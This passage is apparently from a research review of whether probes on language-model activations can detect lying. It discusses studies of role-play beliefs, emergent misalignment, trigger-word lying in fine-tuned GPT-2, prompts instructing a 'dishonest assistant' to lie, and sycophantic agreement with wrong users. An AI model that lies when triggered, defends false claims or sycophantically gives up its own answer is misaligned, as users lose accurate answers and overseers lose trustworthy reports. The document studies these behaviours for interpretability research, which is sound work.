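Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements with no speaker, and another on the same statements in the assistant's turn. Both probes read the marker at the end of the turn. With the characters, the probe trained on bare statements scored 0.900 with separate prompts and 0.898 with the same prompt, while the probe trained on the assistant's turn scored 0.899 and 0.885. Training on the assistant's apparent claims therefore gave no advantage there. It did help on two of the smaller tests, so the chat format has some effect, but most of the signal seems to come from the sentence.

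In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also used truth probes on role-play, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then tested them on claims that historical figures would have accepted but that are false today. For example, Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. In the main experiment, the claims were in the user's turn, so the model asserted nothing and m had no value. Scoring the claims in the model's turn instead did not significantly change the results, as expected if the signal depends on the sentence rather than the speaker.

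The experiment is more useful as evidence about belief. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When the researchers presented such a claim as the model's own and then challenged it, the model stood by the claim 14% of the time. These results suggest that the model usually keeps its modern belief during role-play, so the character's words can contradict that belief. However, the probes may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

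Deeper training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which also teaches a model to reflect on itself as the character, raised the scores by 0.124, and the model then defended 62% of the character's false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave maliciously in general. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of its false claims across all topics. If a model believes its false claims, there is no mismatch between belief and output for a probe to detect.

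### When the true sentence counts as the lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on true and false claims of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They averaged the layer 33 activations over each reply and fitted a logistic regression probe for each kind of claim. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others.

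For all but the ethical claims, the researchers made false sentences from true ones by adding "not" or changing a detail. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" became "Berlin is the capital of France". True negated sentences, such as "Berlin is not the capital of France", are therefore mostly missing. That leaves three of the four cells, which a line can separate using b and s alone.

Probes trained on the five kinds of claim scored about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one of these, the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

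These labels are reversed relative to the definition of m, since a true statement agrees with the model's belief regardless of the prompt. A perfect mismatch probe would score close to 0 on this dataset, so a low score is not evidence against a mismatch feature. But 0.55 is not close to 0. The truth probes apparently stop tracking truth under this prompt, which a probe for m should not do.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, including this one. It puts true statements on the honest side when the user asks for a fact and on the dishonest side when the user asks for dishonesty. No linear probe could do this if the effects of truth and prompt just added up in the activations, so the network seems to combine them. (The two kinds of prompt come with different sentences, so the probe might instead be using different truth directions for different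 topics.) The combination represents whether a statement does what the user wants. It has the same XOR form as m, but with truth and instruction as inputs instead of belief and assertion. A direction that works on all these datasets can't be a mismatch direction, which would give the opposite labels on the expectation-inverted set.

Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions lie on a spectrum, from those that work for nearly every kind of truth to those that work for only one. They isolated both sorts by finding a direction, removing it from the activations and searching again. Their work suggests that a failed transfer doesn't prove that no shared direction exists. But a direction may fit the labels of many datasets by combining several features, as their general direction probably does.

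### A user who is wrong

The other dataset on which truth probes scored about 0.55 contains sycophantic answers, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. These answers are closer to lying than most honesty data because no prompt asks for a falsehood. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question with a message from an invented expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favored a particular answer. In the honest examples, the expert favored the model's original answer. In the dishonest ones, the expert favored a different answer and the model switched to it.

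The dataset contains a match and a mismatch for each question. The researchers defined belief by the model's own earlier answer rather than by the facts. In one version, they kept answers that the model gave with more than 50% confidence, whether right or wrong, so some matches could be sincere errors. The results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

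Even so, a probe can score well without detecting m. The model agrees with the expert in every example, so its reply contradicts its earlier answer exactly when the expert does. A probe that detects only whether the expert disagrees with that earlier answer would fit all the labels, and it could do so before the model replies. The examples include none in which the expert disagrees and the model keeps its earlier answer. Such cases should be common, because Llama gave in only 8.5% of the time. If the probe also flagged those replies, it would be detecting the disagreement rather than the lie.

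The model may also have changed its belief. Deferring to a physics professor on a physics question can be reasonable, and Llama deferred more often when it was less confident. If the expert's message changed the model's belief, its answer was honest, and a truth probe was right not to flag it. That possibility weakens the evidence from the poor transfer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth did better on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods, but it could also mean that chat training makes models more likely to accept what users tell them.

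### The same heads for sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* makes a stronger claim, that sycophancy and lying share a circuit of attention heads. The experiments cover twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each head gets one score for sycophancy and one for lying, based on how much its output changes between two sets of prompts. In the sycophancy prompts, a user says what they believe the answer to a question is and asks, "Am I correct?" In the lying prompts, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Between 40% and 87% of the highest-scoring heads were the same for both behaviors, with 13 of the top 15 shared in Gemma 2 2B.

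Both sets of prompts compare a wrong claim with a correct one, and the measurement comes at the last token before the model answers, when it has not yet asserted anything. The shared signal is that somebody else's claim is wrong, which the model can register whether it goes on to agree, object or refuse. The overlap between the two sets of heads is unsurprising, since both tasks require the model to check a claim against its knowledge.

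The paper also tests explicit lying, using prompts that tell a "dishonest assistant" to assert a wrong answer. Across seven models, the overlap between the lying heads and the sycophancy heads was between 25% and 74%. Here too the measurement comes before the lie, and the honest prompts have different instructions from the dishonest ones.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%. Silencing control heads with equally large output weights had much less effect, so the shared heads make Gemma less likely to agree with wrong users. But silencing them barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false questions (69% to 70%). If these heads were the model's only way to detect false statements, that accuracy should have dropped sharply, so the model probably has other ways to detect them.

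The effect also varies between models. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing their outputs with average values had no clear effect, although removing the sycophancy direction did raise agreement.

Further training reduced sycophancy from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the number of common heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The paper presents these heads as a detector that survives safety training. If the heads carried m, their signal should have become rarer as the model stopped agreeing with false claims. If they detect the user's mistakes, the signal should be as common as before, because the users are wrong just as often.

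### Wrong without knowing better

A dishonest model and a mistaken one can give the same false answer, so a model that is wrong without knowing better is a useful control for any lie detector. Nyoma (2026) tried to build such a control in *Rift* by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-2. One learned to answer simple questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and then to answer wrongly. The other learned only the wrong answers. When the trigger is present, the first model should know the truth while answering falsely, whereas the second should have no correct belief to contradict.

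Nyoma compared them with a measure of how many directions the activations spread over. For a prompt of L tokens, the activations at one layer form a table with L rows, whose strength along its independent directions is σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the measure is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ).

On 20 held-out facts, GPT-2 small's average was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the model trained only on wrong answers, and 0.076 for honest answers. Since both models give the same wrong answers, Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with what the model knows.

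The control is a good idea, but the trigger is a problem because it appears only in the lying model's prompts and makes them longer. A ten-token prompt has at most ten values of σ, so at most two fall outside the first eight. Adding two tokens raises that limit to four. Nyoma matched prompt lengths in a later experiment on another model, but not in this one. We also don't know what the second model believed, because fine-tuning on a few dozen wrong answers may leave the original knowledge in place. Even without these problems, the measure couldn't show a mismatch feature, because it describes a whole table of activations rather than a direction.

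### Readable but not steerable

Nyoma found a linear direction in Qwen2.5 1.5B by averaging the difference between activations for lies and for honest answers. Linear probes on such activations separated lies from honest answers perfectly, even on new topics. However, Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned the role-play template that all the lies shared. Nyoma also did not test the direction on cases where the model was wrong because it did not know the right answer.

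Adding the direction to honest runs on eight facts never produced a plausible false answer, at any layer or strength. Strong steering made the text incoherent, and moderate steering produced statements of uncertainty, so the direction may partly encode uncertainty. Subtracting it from runs in which the model lied never restored the correct answer. This evidence is weak because it comes from only eight facts and one small model. In GPT-2 small, however, steering with a similar direction raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.

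Ying and colleagues found a similar gap in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Steering with directions for single kinds of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, by an average of 0.05 on a log scale. Steering with the most general direction reduced that preference by 0.07.

Neither experiment rules out a mismatch feature. A direction that only records a conflict needn't cause one, as with the error signals in maths problems. Adding that direction should make the model correct itself or answer "yes" to "Did you lie?", rather than invent a lie.

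### Which cells the data fill

The table lists the simplest features that fit each set of labels. "Falsity" means the model represents the sentence as false, regardless of who states it. Scores are AUCs unless the table gives another unit.

| Data | Model and main result | Cells filled | Simpler features that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' true statements, as used by von Klinski and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.824 with the same character's prompt | matches only | instruction to lie |
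| Von Klinski and colleagues, separate prompts | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.980 for the best probe | all four | role-play, falsity |
| Von Klinski and colleagues, same character's prompt | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.976 for the best probe | all four | falsity |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, historical claims | Llama 3.3 70B: false beliefs rise by 0.05 after fine-tuning | none, as the user states the claims | falsity, plausibility |
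| Ying and colleagues, five kinds of truth | Llama 3.3 70B: above 0.95 within each kind | mostly three | falsity, or belief and "not" added together |
| Ying and colleagues, expectation-inverted | Llama 3.3 70B: about 0.55 for truth probes | matches and mismatches, with the labels reversed | expectation |
| Ying and colleagues, sycophancy | Llama 3.3 70B: about 0.55 for truth probes | a match and a mismatch for each question | disagreement with the user, uncertainty |
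| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | Twelve models: 40–87% of top heads shared | none, as the model hasn't answered yet | falsity of the user's claim |
| Nyoma, trained lies | GPT-2 small: measure of spread 2.1 times higher than in the control | a match and a mismatch for each question | trigger, prompt length |
| Nyoma, role-play lies | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 0 of 8 facts steered | a match and a mismatch for each question | role-play, uncertainty |

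### The best case for a mismatch feature

Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe offers some support for a mismatch feature. It can't rely on the instruction, the character or the word "yes", yet it separates the assistant's true claims from a character's false ones in three models. A linear probe can do this only if the network has already combined the claim with its stored knowledge. For replies the model produced itself, a mismatch feature would have to encode that the claim contradicts this knowledge.

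The probe trained on replies that contradict information in the system prompt adds to this case, because it also detected replies that contradict knowledge from training. It scored 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 in the three models when both replies followed the same character's prompt, so the two kinds of conflict may share a direction. The effect of silencing heads in Gemma 2 shows that at least one model uses a comparison between a claim and its own knowledge. Once a model's own words are part of its input, the same heads could compare those words with its knowledge too.

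### The best case against it

A general signal for falsity could also explain these successes, even if it doesn't encode who is speaking or whether the speaker is sincere. Tracking which sentences are false is useful to a model when it processes text, and separately tracking its own lies is much less useful. Probes trained on bare statements did as well with the characters as probes trained on the assistant's statements. None of these datasets includes a quotation or a denial of someone else's claim, where a statement can contain a false clause without being dishonest.

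The truth probes failed when the labels didn't match whether the statements were false. They were near chance under the prompt to pretend to be dishonest, although the same statements were still true or false. They also did poorly on sycophancy, the only dataset here in which the model abandons its own answer without being told to lie or play a role. The model may have changed its mind in those cases, but then the dataset contains few real mismatches between belief and output, so it can't support a mismatch feature either.

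The intervention experiments don't add evidence for a mismatch signal. Silencing attention heads changed how models responded to a user's claim before the models had made any claim of their own. Steering either changed how well models chose correct answers or failed to make them lie. In these experiments, researchers never switched on a candidate mismatch signal after an honest reply to check whether the model would take the reply back.
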